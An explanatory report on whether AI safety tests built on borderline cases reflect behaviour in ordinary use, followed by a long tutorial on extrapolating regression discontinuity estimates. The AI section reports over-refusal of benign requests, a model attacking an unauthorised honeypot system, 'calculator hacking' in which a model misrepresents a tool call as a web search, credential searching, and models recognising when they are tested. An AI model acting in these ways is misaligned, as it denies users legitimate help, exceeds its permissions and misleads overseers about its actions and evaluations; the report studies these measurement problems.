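# Whether safety tests on borderline cases show how an AI system behaves in ordinary use

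## What borderline tests measure and why ordinary use may differ

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and outside testers check what the model does when a request could cause harm, when breaking a rule would help it complete a task, or when its knowledge might help someone make a weapon. The company then publishes the results in the model's safety report, called a system card. Much of this testing concentrates on borderline cases, which are inputs close to a decision boundary, where a system switches from one decision to another, such as from answering to refusing. A small change to one of these inputs could change the decision.

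"Ordinary use" means the full mix of inputs that a deployed system receives, in the proportions in which they arrive. Borderline cases are a small part of that mix, and most requests are nowhere near borderline, such as rewriting an email or fixing a bug. Whether testers can learn much about the rest of the mix from a score on borderline cases depends on what they want to know.

### Three kinds of borderline evidence

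The most familiar kind of borderline case is a prompt near a refusal boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a picture that pokes fun at a well-known politician while respecting the politician's rights. LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B refused because the picture might be disrespectful. This is an example of over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the model should have answered.

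The boundary between requests a language model answers and requests it refuses is not sharp. The model samples its replies, so it can answer a request once and refuse the same request the next time. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) therefore treats refusal as a probability for each input, and locates the boundary using pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in what the writer intends. Most over-refusal tests consider each prompt on its own and count refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that this doesn't show whether a rewording with the same meaning would change the model's decision.

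A test writer's label also doesn't determine where a model starts refusing. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests at five levels of harm. The models refused requests labelled "borderline" 0.3% of the time and those at the next level, "likely harmful", 57% of the time. Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and infers that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. That is hard to judge because the study used only three wordings of each request, so a measured share near one half could hardly occur. The wording clearly mattered for some requests, though, as GPT-5.2 answered some wordings and refused others for 75 of the 300.

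A second kind of evidence is the staged dilemma, in which the easy way to finish a task is forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one built on ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI took the hardest exercises and added a honeypot, a nearby system that contained a second flag and was easier to break into than the real target. The model had no permission to attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum reasoning effort and without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs.

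Then there are capability tests near a safeguard threshold. Here the decision belongs to the developer, and what lies near the boundary is the model's score. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards once it judges that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. One of the four tests behind that judgment has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that rarely gets written down, and OpenAI compares the result with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%. It had refused many of the questions, however, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers the score rose to 90%. The model falls on one side of the line or the other depending on a scoring rule. (Two of the other three tests also came out above their thresholds, and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards.)

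### Why evaluators look there

Easy tests can't measure further improvement once models stop failing them. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, its recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of forbidden requests, and the company said the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an over-refusal rate of 0% on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, sent without any added instructions. That is a good result, but it leaves no failures for a tester to use in comparing the model with the next one.

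OpenAI responded with a harder test set, which this report calls Challenging Prompts. The company draws the set from recorded user conversations and builds it around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, and repeats the warning in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

Testing is much more efficient when the inputs cause failures more often. Suppose a tester wants to collect 100 failures, enough to sort them by type and compare two models. The tester needs about 550 inputs if the model fails on 18% of them, but more than 52,000 if it fails on 0.19%, and a person or program has to grade every response.

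### The failure rate as a weighted sum

A failure rate is the share of responses that break a stated safety standard, and it means little until one says which inputs it covers. Divide the inputs into kinds. Let $w_k$ be the share of inputs that belong to kind $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that the model fails on an input of that kind. The failure rate is then

$$F = \sum_k w_k\, p_k .$$

The probabilities $p_k$ depend on the model, while the shares $w_k$ depend on who supplies the inputs. Users and test designers supply inputs in different shares, so the same model has different failure rates on the two sets even if its behavior doesn't change.

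The invented figures below illustrate how much a model's results on borderline tests can differ from its behavior in ordinary use. The standard for failure might include needless refusals and false reports of completed work as well as dangerous answers, so a model can also fail on a harmless request.

| Kind of request | Share of ordinary use | Share of test set | Old model's failure probability | New model's failure probability |
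|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 99% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Borderline | 0.9% | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Clearly harmful | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| **Failure rate in ordinary use** | | | **0.19%** | **0.29%** |
| **Failure rate on the test set** | | | **18.1%** | **9.1%** |

For the old model in ordinary use, the sum is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.009 × 20% + 0.001 × 1%, or about 0.19%. On the test set it is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1%, or 18.1%, which is about 95 times the ordinary rate. Taking 18.1% as a forecast of daily experience would be a serious mistake, but readers can easily avoid it if they know how the designers built the set.

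Test scores can be more misleading when they are used to compare models. The new model halves the failures on borderline requests, and its test score improves from 18.1% to 9.1%, but it now fails on 0.2% of harmless requests. In a million ordinary requests, the old model fails on 99 harmless ones, 1,800 borderline ones and 10 harmful ones, while the new model fails on 1,980, 900 and 10. The new model makes 900 fewer errors on the requests the test covers but 1,881 more on harmless requests, which the test leaves out, so its overall failure rate rises to about 0.29%.

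Any failure probability above roughly 0.1% on harmless requests cancels the whole gain, so a rise to 0.2% is more than enough. The test set contains no harmless requests, so a test score of 9.1% is compatible with any failure probability in the table's row for harmless requests.

The formula makes two simplifications that matter when real numbers go into it. It counts every failure equally, although one dangerous answer to a clearly harmful request may do more damage than hundreds of needless refusals. Each $p_k$ is also an average over a group that someone has defined, so it depends on what the group includes. Gondil's 0.3% and 57% came from neighboring levels of harm, and a tester who merged the two into one "borderline" group could get almost any average between those figures by changing the mix. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in OR-Bench, an older set of about 80,000 prompts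 written to provoke over-refusal. A significant portion of the prompts were close to plainly benign ones in the models' internal representations, and models seldom refused that portion.

An "input" is everything the model receives, including any standing instructions from the company that runs the product. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 failed on about 5.3% of clearly harmful single requests without such instructions, and on about 0.5% of the same kind of requests with the instructions used in Anthropic's consumer app.

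### How often a model fails, and what a refusal does to a person

So far the question has been how often a model fails. Anyone with access to the model can measure this directly by sending it any input, including harmless ones, repeatedly. The 0.2% failure rate in the example went unnoticed only because nobody tested for it. Sending about 1,500 harmless requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. The difficulties in measuring failure rates are practical, though some of them are severe.

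More serious failures tend to be rarer, so a test that samples ordinary use may miss the ones that matter most. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave. It reports that the method cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays.

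Grading can also introduce errors. GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor at avoiding hateful content on OpenAI's hard prompts, but OpenAI found that the grader had marked it down for translating hateful text on request, which OpenAI's policies allow. Such mistakes matter more in ordinary use because true failures are so rare there. If a grader wrongly flags one response in a thousand, half or more of its flags could be wrong.

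The last obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify material as test or real use, the model labelled traditional test sets as tests almost every time, but real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time. Recognition doesn't necessarily change behavior. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the choices moved, or how far. Without that information, a tester can query the model on any input and still not know how it would respond to the same input from a real user.

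Tests that only query a system cannot show how a refusal affects the person asking. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a common drug is dangerous, and the system refuses. She might find the figure in a reference book within a minute, or she might guess. The effect of the refusal is the difference between what happens to her afterward and what would have happened if the system had answered, and only one of these takes place. Running the model again will produce the answer she would have received, but it will not show what she would have done with it.

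Counts of refusals or interventions show how often people encounter a safeguard, but not how it affects them. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests, which a less capable model then answers. This figure doesn't show whether the people affected lost an afternoon's work or didn't notice.

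Economists have long had this problem with scholarships, medical treatments and anything else that a person either gets or doesn't. One of their methods, regression discontinuity, compares people just above and just below the cutoff for getting the treatment, assuming that the two groups are otherwise alike. The estimate holds for people near the cutoff. The same limit applies to estimating how an AI system's refusals affect people, because far from the boundary the system refuses everyone or answers everyone, which leaves no one to compare them with. The problem doesn't apply in full to failure rates, because a tester with enough money and patience can test cases far from the boundary.

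### Should results from the boundary carry over?

Testers seldom have that much money or patience, so they assume that a model that handles hard cases should also handle easy ones. This is reasonable if the model in effect gives each request a noisy score for harm and refuses those above a cutoff. Most of its mistakes will then be on requests that score near the cutoff. A request to rewrite an email scores so far below it that noise almost never causes a refusal. If training makes the scores less noisy, errors become rarer on all requests, and the failure rate on borderline requests is an upper limit on the rate for others.

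Pan and colleagues compressed models' internal representations into two dimensions and found that harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters. Prompts of the kind that models wrongly refuse often lay near the border between the two. However, the researchers drew those prompts from a set written to look dangerous, so the analysis was unlikely to reveal failures on ordinary-looking requests.

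OpenAI's newer results provide more direct evidence. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the honeypot that GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked in more than half of its runs. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own employees with both models, flags for serious misbehavior fell from 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 with GPT-6 Astra. This is only one pair of models, and the two improvements differ greatly in size, but GPT-6 Astra did better in both settings.

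One argument against generalizing from borderline tests is that failures far from the boundary may have other causes. OpenAI's replay study found a model using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. This behavior, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, was the most frequent misalignment it found in any of the models it studied. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, meaning that the model has learned to collect a training reward without doing what the reward was for. Because arithmetic isn't a borderline request, more training on sensitive requests would not obviously fix the problem, and OpenAI concedes that narrower tests might never reveal such behavior.

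In the coding replay, most kinds of flag became rarer with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the related concern that some misbehavior may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

A better score can also come from moving the cutoff instead of reducing the noise. *Safety for Whom?* describes how training a model to refuse harmful prompts can make it refuse benign ones too. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, that looks like progress. Under the noise account, failures on plain requests should fall along with borderline ones, but this doesn't follow if the cutoff has moved or the failure comes from an unrelated bad habit. Calculator hacking, unlike over-refusal of jokes about politicians, doesn't seem to depend on how close a request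 is to a boundary. We can't tell in advance which kind of failure an unseen one will be.

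## What an estimate at a cutoff shows, and how far its own data reach

The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell proposed regression discontinuity in 1960, and it is now a standard method in economics. Applying its estimates to people farther from the cutoff requires more assumptions, but not always more data.

### Why a jump at the cutoff can be an effect

In 2014 Colombia introduced Ser Pilo Paga, a scholarship for students from poorer families who had done well on a national test. The government ranked families on a wealth index and offered the scholarship to high-scoring students on the poorer side of a cutoff. Suppose we want to know whether the offer got more of these students into higher education.

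The index is the running variable, the score that the government compares with the cutoff. Researchers usually arrange the scale so that people at or above the cutoff get the treatment, so here a higher score means a poorer family. Each student has two potential outcomes: whether she would enroll with the offer and whether she would enroll without it. The effect of the offer on her is the difference between the two, but researchers see only one of these outcomes.

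Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because the first group is poorer and would probably enroll less often anyway. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give an example where this kind of comparison gets even the direction of the effect wrong. In 2,629 Turkish municipalities after the 1994 mayoral elections, a smaller percentage of young women finished high school where an Islamic party had won than elsewhere. But among close elections, the percentage was higher where the party had barely won than where it had barely lost. The overall comparison hid the mayor's effect because women's education tended to be lower where Islamic parties had more support.

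To state the idea exactly, let $\mu_1(x)$ be the average outcome that people with score $x$ would have with the treatment, and $\mu_0(x)$ the average they would have without it. The average effect at that score is $\tau(x) = \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)$. Researchers observe $\mu_1$ at and above the cutoff $c$, and $\mu_0$ below it. The continuity assumption is that neither average jumps at $c$. Students just below the cutoff then show how students at the cutoff would have done without the offer, and the effect there equals the jump in observed outcomes $Y$:

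$$\tau(c) = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x].$$

Researchers use only people within a chosen distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth. They fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Okamoto (2026), in *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity*, did this for 19,738 Colombian students from metropolitan areas, with a bandwidth of 3.8 index points. The offer raised the probability of enrolling by about 26 percentage points.

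Continuity can fail if people can choose their side of the cutoff. If families could understate their wealth by exactly the right amount, the students just above the cutoff would include those with the most determined parents, and these students might have enrolled without any help. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call this precise manipulation the most important threat to the method. Studying harder for an exam doesn't cause the same problem, because luck still decides whether a student near the cutoff ends up above or below it. A second benefit that begins at the same score would also be a problem, because the jump would combine the effects of both.

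### When crossing the cutoff only changes the chance of treatment

The 26 points are the effect of an offer. The cutoff fully determines who gets an offer, which economists call a sharp design. It does not fully determine who receives funding, since some students turn an offer down and others may find similar funding elsewhere. A design is fuzzy when crossing the cutoff changes the chance of treatment by less than 100 percentage points. A design would also be fuzzy if a risk score made an AI system more likely to refuse without fully determining whether it did.

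The fuzzy estimate divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatment. With $D = 1$ for people who receive the treatment and $D = 0$ for the rest, it is

$$\tau_F(c) = \frac{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]}{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[D \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[D \mid X = x]}.$$

Suppose 10% of students just below a cutoff receive a scholarship and 60% of those just above it do, and enrollment is 13 percentage points higher just above the cutoff. The cutoff changed whether half of the students got the scholarship. If the scholarship explains the whole difference in enrollment, it must have raised enrollment among that half by an average of 13 / 0.5 = 26 points.

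This reasoning needs two more assumptions. The first is that no student would take the scholarship only when ineligible, which is the opposite of what the rule encourages. The second is that crossing the cutoff affects enrollment only through the scholarship itself. The second would be false if news of qualifying gave some students the confidence to apply to university, even though they never took the money.

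The estimate covers only "compliers" at the cutoff, the students who receive the scholarship if they qualify and go without if they don't. In the example, they are half of the students at that single score. Another 10% would get the money whether or not they qualified, and 40% would never get it. The effect on those students could be quite different.

### Why the estimate is local

Away from the cutoff, one of the two averages is always missing. Every student well above it gets an offer, so nobody observes $\mu_0$ there, and no student well below it gets one, so nobody observes $\mu_1$ there. A larger sample would make estimates of the observed averages more precise but give no information about the missing ones. In a randomized trial, by contrast, some people at every score get the treatment and others don't. Statisticians call this condition overlap, which means that every kind of case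 they want to draw conclusions about had some chance of being observed both with and without the treatment. Regression discontinuity is an extreme example of a design that lacks overlap.

How much this limit matters in practice depends on how many cases are near the cutoff. In the Turkish elections, the Islamic party lost by 28 percentage points on average and won in only 12% of municipalities, so most places were far from a tie. Voters in a secular stronghold probably differ in politics and religion from those in a closely divided town, so, as Cattaneo and colleagues point out, the positive effect in divided towns doesn't show what an Islamic mayor would have done in a stronghold. They also describe a hypothetical case in which the effect is zero at the cutoff but positive at some scores and negative at others. Someone who saw only the estimate would wrongly conclude that the treatment did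 nothing.

### The slope of the effect

Researchers can still learn something about nearby scores from the data they have. The economists Yingying Dong and Arthur Lewbel showed in 2015 how to estimate whether the effect is growing or shrinking as the score passes the cutoff. If both averages are smooth enough to have a slope at $c$, then the slope of observed outcomes just above the cutoff is the slope of $\mu_1$, and the slope just below it is the slope of $\mu_0$. The difference is the treatment-effect derivative:

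$$\tau'(c) = \lim_{x \downarrow c} \frac{d}{dx}E[Y \mid X = x] \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow c} \frac{d}{dx}E[Y \mid X = x].$$

The two fitted lines already contain this number. The gap between them at the cutoff is the effect, and the difference between their slopes is the derivative. A derivative near zero suggests that people slightly to either side would experience about the same effect. Otherwise, one can extend the effect as a straight line to a score at distance $d$ from the cutoff:

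$$\tau(c + d) \approx \tau(c) + \tau'(c)\, d.$$

Suppose a school gives an entrance test scored from 0 to 1 and puts everyone with at least 0.4 into an advanced class. At the end of the year, all students sit the same exam, marked out of 100. Those who barely missed the advanced class average 60 and those who barely got in average 55, so the class lowers marks at the cutoff by 5 points. For each additional 0.1 of entrance score, marks rise by 3 points in the ordinary class and 4 points in the advanced class. The effect of the advanced class therefore rises by 1 point for each 0.1, so its derivative is 10 points per unit of score. The approximation is $-5 + 10d$, where $d$ is the student's entrance score minus 0.4. It predicts that the advanced class lowers the mark of a student who scored 0.6 by 3 points and has no effect on the mark of a student who scored 0.9.

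In a fuzzy design the effect is a ratio, so its derivative follows the quotient rule. If $\tau_Y$ and $\tau_D$ are the jumps in outcomes and in treatment, and $\tau_Y'$ and $\tau_D'$ are the corresponding differences in slope, then

$$\tau_F'(c) = \frac{\tau_Y'\,\tau_D - \tau_Y\,\tau_D'}{\tau_D^2}.$$

The second term corrects for the possibility that crossing a cutoff would change take-up by more at some scores than at others.

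Dong and Lewbel wanted to predict what would happen if a government moved its cutoff a little. This requires also assuming that the averages stay the same after the move. If the school lowered its cutoff to 0.3 and the teacher slowed down for the new students, the old slopes would no longer reliably predict what would happen.

### Why the predicted zero is fragile

The prediction for students at 0.9 depends on the effect following a straight line over half the scale, but the slopes come from students near 0.4. Slight curvature would make the prediction wrong. Suppose the true effect is $-5 + 10d - 10d^2$. This curve has the same value and slope as the straight line at the cutoff, but it peaks at −2.5, so the advanced class hurts students at every score. With a plus sign on the last term, the effect instead reaches zero 0.37 above the cutoff. Within 0.1 of the cutoff, both curves stay within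 0.1 of a point of the straight line, and no realistic sample would be large enough to tell the three apart there.

Sampling error would be a problem even if the effect really were a straight line. Write $V$ for the variance of the estimated effect, $V'$ for the variance of the estimated derivative and $C$ for their covariance. The variance of the extrapolated effect is then

$$V + 2dC + d^2 V'.$$

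The last term grows with the square of the distance. If the standard errors are 1 point for the effect and 4 points per unit for the derivative, and the two errors are uncorrelated, the 95% confidence interval at the cutoff runs from about −7 to −3. At a distance of 0.5 it runs from −4.4 to 4.4, so the school couldn't tell whether the class helps or harms these students.

### Estimating the effect and its slope together

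Economists rarely report the derivative. Okamoto searched 70 regression discontinuity studies that leading economics journals published between 2020 and 2024. Only 26 contained terms such as "external validity" or "extrapolate", and none reported the derivative. The keyword search may have missed discussions that used other terms, but it probably missed few estimates.

To address this, he estimates the effect and the derivative together, from the same two lines that researchers already fit. The method subtracts an estimate of the error from fitting straight lines to curved data, then uses the joint distribution of the two estimates to draw an ellipse. In large samples, the ellipse contains the true pair of values 95% of the time. Two separate 95% intervals wouldn't guarantee this, because either could miss.

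The ellipse applies only at the cutoff. To go beyond the cutoff, Okamoto assumes the effect follows a straight line over some window and draws a confidence band around that line. As a rule of thumb, he extends the window one bandwidth to either side. A reader who thinks this window is too wide can still use the published band over any narrower interval where she believes the line is straight.

For the Colombian scholarship, the estimated derivative was close to zero. The band showed a positive effect from 4 index points on the wealthier side of the cutoff to 3 points on the poorer side, a range that includes more than 16% of the students in the sample. Moving the cutoff 4 points toward wealthier families would raise the share of students with an offer from 66% to about 76%. Okamoto projects that this would raise enrollment by about 2.6 percentage points.

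Okamoto tested the straight-line assumption by checking for curvature. The estimate was 0.009 with a p-value of 0.89, so there was no sign that the assumption was wrong. This is weak support, because a curvature of 0.009 would change the effect at the edge of the window by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.009 \times 4^2$, or about 7 percentage points. That is more than a quarter of the effect at the cutoff, and the test couldn't distinguish it from zero.

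His other example is a legal settlement that gave low-scoring elementary schools in California an extra $96.90 per student for textbooks. Test scores rose at the cutoff, but the derivative was negative, meaning the effect shrank for schools that performed worse. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero for schools only slightly below the cutoff, so the money may have helped the most troubled schools least. The straight-line assumption is more doubtful here, because the test for curvature gave a p-value of 0.056.

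Simulations give some idea of how much a wrong assumption matters. Okamoto generated samples of 1,000 observations with scores from −5 to 5 and a cutoff at 0. When the true effect was a straight line, a band over the entire range contained all of it in about 94% of samples, close to the intended 95%. When the effect was curved, the same kind of band contained all of it in only 87% of samples, but a band reaching 1 unit to either side of the cutoff still contained all of the effect within that range in 94%.

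### Bounds instead of a single number

Extending the effect as a straight line also wastes information. The school in the example has the advanced-class marks of students with an entrance score of 0.9 and lacks only the marks they would have earned in the ordinary class. Sun (2023), in *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, therefore treats extrapolation as a missing-data problem. One can limit the values that the average of the missing marks could take, rather than guess it, and calculate the range of effects that remain possible.

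Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, start from monotonicity, here the assumption that $\mu_0$ never falls as the score rises. A student above the cutoff would then do at least as well without the treatment as students at the cutoff do without it. It follows that, for any score $x$ above $c$,

$$\tau(x) \le \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(c).$$

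In the school example, students above the cutoff would average at least 60 in the ordinary class. Those with an entrance score of 0.5 average 59 in the advanced class, so being there lowers their average by at least 1 point. The same argument shows some harm on average at every score between 0.4 and 0.525, the score at which the advanced-class average reaches 60. Above 0.525, the argument only limits the possible benefit. Students at 0.9 average 75, so they gain at most 15 points on average. Monotonicity doesn't limit how much they might lose, so the only limit on their loss comes from the maximum score of 100.

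A limit on how fast the missing average can change gives bounds on both sides. If its slope never exceeds $C$ in either direction, the effect at distance $d$ lies within

$$\mu_1(c+d) - \mu_0(c) \pm C d,$$

an interval of width $2Cd$. Adding monotonicity cuts the width to $Cd$, because the missing average can then only rise. One can also limit how fast the slope itself changes. With a maximum curvature of $K$, the interval is

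$$\mu_1(c+d) - \mu_0(c) - \mu_0'(c)\,d \pm \tfrac{1}{2}Kd^2.$$

Its width is $Kd^2$, which is tiny near the cutoff and grows faster the farther you move from it. The table applies these formulas to the school, with $C$ set to 60 points per unit of score and $K$ set to 40, and ignores sampling error.

| Assumption | Effect 0.1 above the cutoff | Effect 0.3 above | Effect 0.5 above |
|---|---|---|---|
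| The effect follows a straight line | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Ordinary-class marks never fall as the entrance score rises | −41 to −1 | −33 to 7 | −25 to 15 |
| Ordinary-class marks change by at most 6 points per 0.1 of score | −7 to 5 | −11 to 25 | −15 to 45 |
| Both of the last two | −7 to −1 | −11 to 7 | −15 to 15 |
| Ordinary-class marks have limited curvature | −4.2 to −3.8 | −3.8 to −0.2 | −5 to 5 |

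Every interval that relies on a limit to slope or curvature widens with distance from the cutoff. The interval from monotonicity alone is 40 points wide at every distance, so it is too wide for most purposes at 0.1 but gets no wider by 0.5. Okamoto and Ozaki find the same pattern in real data, where limits on smoothness help most near the cutoff and monotonicity remains useful further away.

Data from above the cutoff cannot show whether the limits are right. Marks in the ordinary class rise by 3 points per 0.1 just below the cutoff, so a limit of 2 would be too strict, but nothing proves that 6 is loose enough. Sun therefore recommends repeating the calculation with looser and looser limits and reporting the limit at which the conclusion changes. At 0.3 above the cutoff, for example, the advanced class is certain to be harmful only if $K$ is below about 44. For anyone who thinks the curvature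 could be 50, the sign of the effect is unknown.

Monotonicity has the same weakness. Researchers can check whether outcomes rise steadily with the score below the cutoff, and a fall there would cast doubt on the assumption. But a steady rise wouldn't show that the assumption holds above the cutoff. The best students might be so bored in the ordinary class that they stop working, and the school can't observe this because it never puts them there.

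Even so, monotonicity can support conclusions well beyond the cutoff. Okamoto and Ozaki (2026), in *On Extrapolation of Treatment Effects in Multiple-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, apply it to the Colombian scholarship by assuming that, without an offer, poorer students would be no more likely to enroll than students at the cutoff. Poorer students who got an offer enrolled at a rate at least about 20 percentage points above the rate just below the cutoff, so the offer must have raised their enrollment by at least that much. This result covers city students from about 2 to 15 index points beyond the cutoff, whereas the straight-line band could confirm a positive effect only up to 3 points. The city students' own data can't give an upper bound nearly as tight, so Okamoto and Ozaki use data from rural students, who had to be poorer to qualify, to get an upper bound of about 25 percentage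 points.

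## Using covariates or several cutoffs to estimate effects further away

Outside information, such as data on Okamoto and Ozaki's rural students or applicants' earlier test results, can help with extrapolation. Using any such source requires an assumption, which researchers can partly check. In a few cases, they have also compared the final estimates with randomized trials.

### When earlier test scores account for the running variable

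Boston has three selective public schools, known as exam schools, which rank applicants on a mix of grades and entrance exam results. Boston Latin School is the hardest to get into and O'Bryant the easiest. The city's long dispute over affirmative action concerned students well below O'Bryant's cutoff, who might gain a place, and students well above Latin School's, who might lose one. In *Wanna Get Away?*, Angrist and Rokkanen (2013) tried to estimate how attending an exam school affects these students.

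Rank alone decides who gets an offer. This complicates comparisons between students with and without offers only because higher-ranked students tend to do better later whether or not they get in. Other records may already account for that tendency. Suppose two applicants have the same background and the same recent state test scores, but one ranks much higher, and gets an offer, because the entrance exam happened to suit her. If that luck doesn't predict her later results, comparing the two students shows the offer's effect.

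Let $Z$ stand for the other recorded characteristics, which statisticians call covariates, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be a student's outcomes with and without an offer. The conditional independence assumption is

$$E[Y(1) \mid X = x, Z = z] = E[Y(1) \mid Z = z],$$

and the same for $Y(0)$. Among students with the same covariates, rank then carries no further information about average outcomes. The method also needs overlap, but of an easier kind than before. No single rank includes both admitted and rejected students, but a single set of covariates can. Write $m_1(z)$ for the average outcome of admitted students with covariates $z$, and $m_0(z)$ for that of rejected students. The effect at any score is then

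$$\tau(x) = E[\,m_1(Z) - m_0(Z) \mid X = x\,].$$

One regression predicts how each student at that score would do with an offer, and another predicts how she would do without one. The average difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect.

Part of the assumption can be tested. Nobody below a cutoff gets an offer and everyone above it does, so if the assumption holds, later results on either side shouldn't rise with rank once a regression includes the covariates. Angrist and Rokkanen checked this with tenth-grade math and English scores on both sides of the O'Bryant and Latin School cutoffs, using students within 10, 15 and 20 percentile points. That makes 24 tests for each grade in which students can enter.

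For students applying to enter in seventh grade, 16 of the 24 tests found a relation at the 5% level. Just below O'Bryant's cutoff, math scores rose by 0.022 standard deviations per percentile point, so students 20 points apart differed by 0.44 standard deviations for reasons the covariates missed. For ninth-grade applicants, only one of the 24 tests found a relation, probably because the covariates included state test scores from seventh and eighth grade, while the younger applicants' latest scores were from fourth grade. Angrist and Rokkanen therefore continued with only the ninth-grade applicants.

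Passing the test can be weak evidence. Only about 50 ninth-grade applicants in the sample were above Latin School's cutoff. Their math scores rose by 0.018 per point, which is steeper than the 0.014 that counted as a clear failure among seventh-grade applicants, but they passed because the standard error was 0.028. Even with a huge sample, the test could only show that rank doesn't predict results without an offer for students below the cutoff. The method needs this to be true of students above it as well.

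The table shows the estimated effects of an offer on ninth-grade applicants' test scores, in standard deviations, with standard errors in parentheses. "Away" means below the cutoff for O'Bryant and above it for Latin School.

| School and subject | At the cutoff | Up to 10 points away | Up to 15 points away | Up to 20 points away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Bryant, English | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.18 (0.05) | 0.20 (0.04) |
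| O'Bryant, math | 0.13 (0.07) | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.04) | 0.16 (0.04) |
| Latin School, English | 0.05 (0.11) | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| Latin School, math | −0.14 (0.08) | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.08 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.09) |

The effects far from the cutoff differ little from those at it. The method could have shown a difference, since it allows the effect to vary with the covariates, and students far from a cutoff have different covariates from those near it. O'Bryant's gain in English is the most convincing because it is steady and precisely estimated. The Latin School estimates are much less certain. They also compare two selective schools, because most applicants who narrowly missed Latin School went to Latin Academy, the second hardest to enter. They leave out the very strongest applicants, since no rejected student had covariates that made an offer almost certain.

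Curves fitted to the same students gave very different estimates of how a Latin School offer affects math scores for students 15 points above the cutoff. A straight line on each side predicted a gain of 0.50, a quadratic 0.41 and a cubic 3.09. The straight-line estimate was statistically significant, although the covariate method found a small average loss among students up to 15 points above the cutoff.

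Angrist and Rokkanen also consider a weaker assumption. Among students with the same covariates, rank may predict results, but it does not predict how much a student gains from an offer. One could then estimate the effect at the cutoff for each kind of student and average these effects, weighting each by that kind's share of the students further away, as in the weighted sum for failure rates. This requires many students of every kind near the cutoff, and in Boston the estimates were too imprecise to use.

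### Treating ability as a hidden variable

The method failed for seventh-grade applicants because a test score is a noisy measure of ability. If two children have the same fourth-grade score and one does much better on the entrance exam two years later, she may have been lucky that day, but she is probably also a better student than her fourth-grade score suggests. Her rank therefore still predicts her later results.

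Rokkanen (2015), in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action*, replaces the earlier scores with ability itself, written $\theta$, which nobody observes. He assumes that among students of equal ability, and with the same grades and background, test scores don't predict later outcomes. The effect at a given rank is then an average over the abilities of the students who have that rank:

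$$\tau(x) = E\big[\,E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \theta] \mid X = x\,\big].$$

To use this formula, he has to work out how much of each test score is ability and how much is noise. Three tests are enough if their errors are unrelated. In the simplest version, the first score is $M_1 = \theta + \nu_1$ and the others are $M_k = \mu_k + \lambda_k\theta + \nu_k$, where $\nu$ is noise. Any two scores vary together only because both depend on ability, so

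$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_3)}{\mathrm{Cov}(M_2, M_3)}.$$

The unknown $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ cancel out. In Rokkanen's data, the fourth-grade English score has a correlation of 0.670 with the entrance exam's reading section and 0.655 with its verbal section, and the two sections have a correlation of 0.735 with each other. Ability would then account for about 0.670 × 0.655 / 0.735, or 60%, of the variation in fourth-grade English scores. (His full model has separate abilities for English and math, with three tests of each, and includes covariates.)

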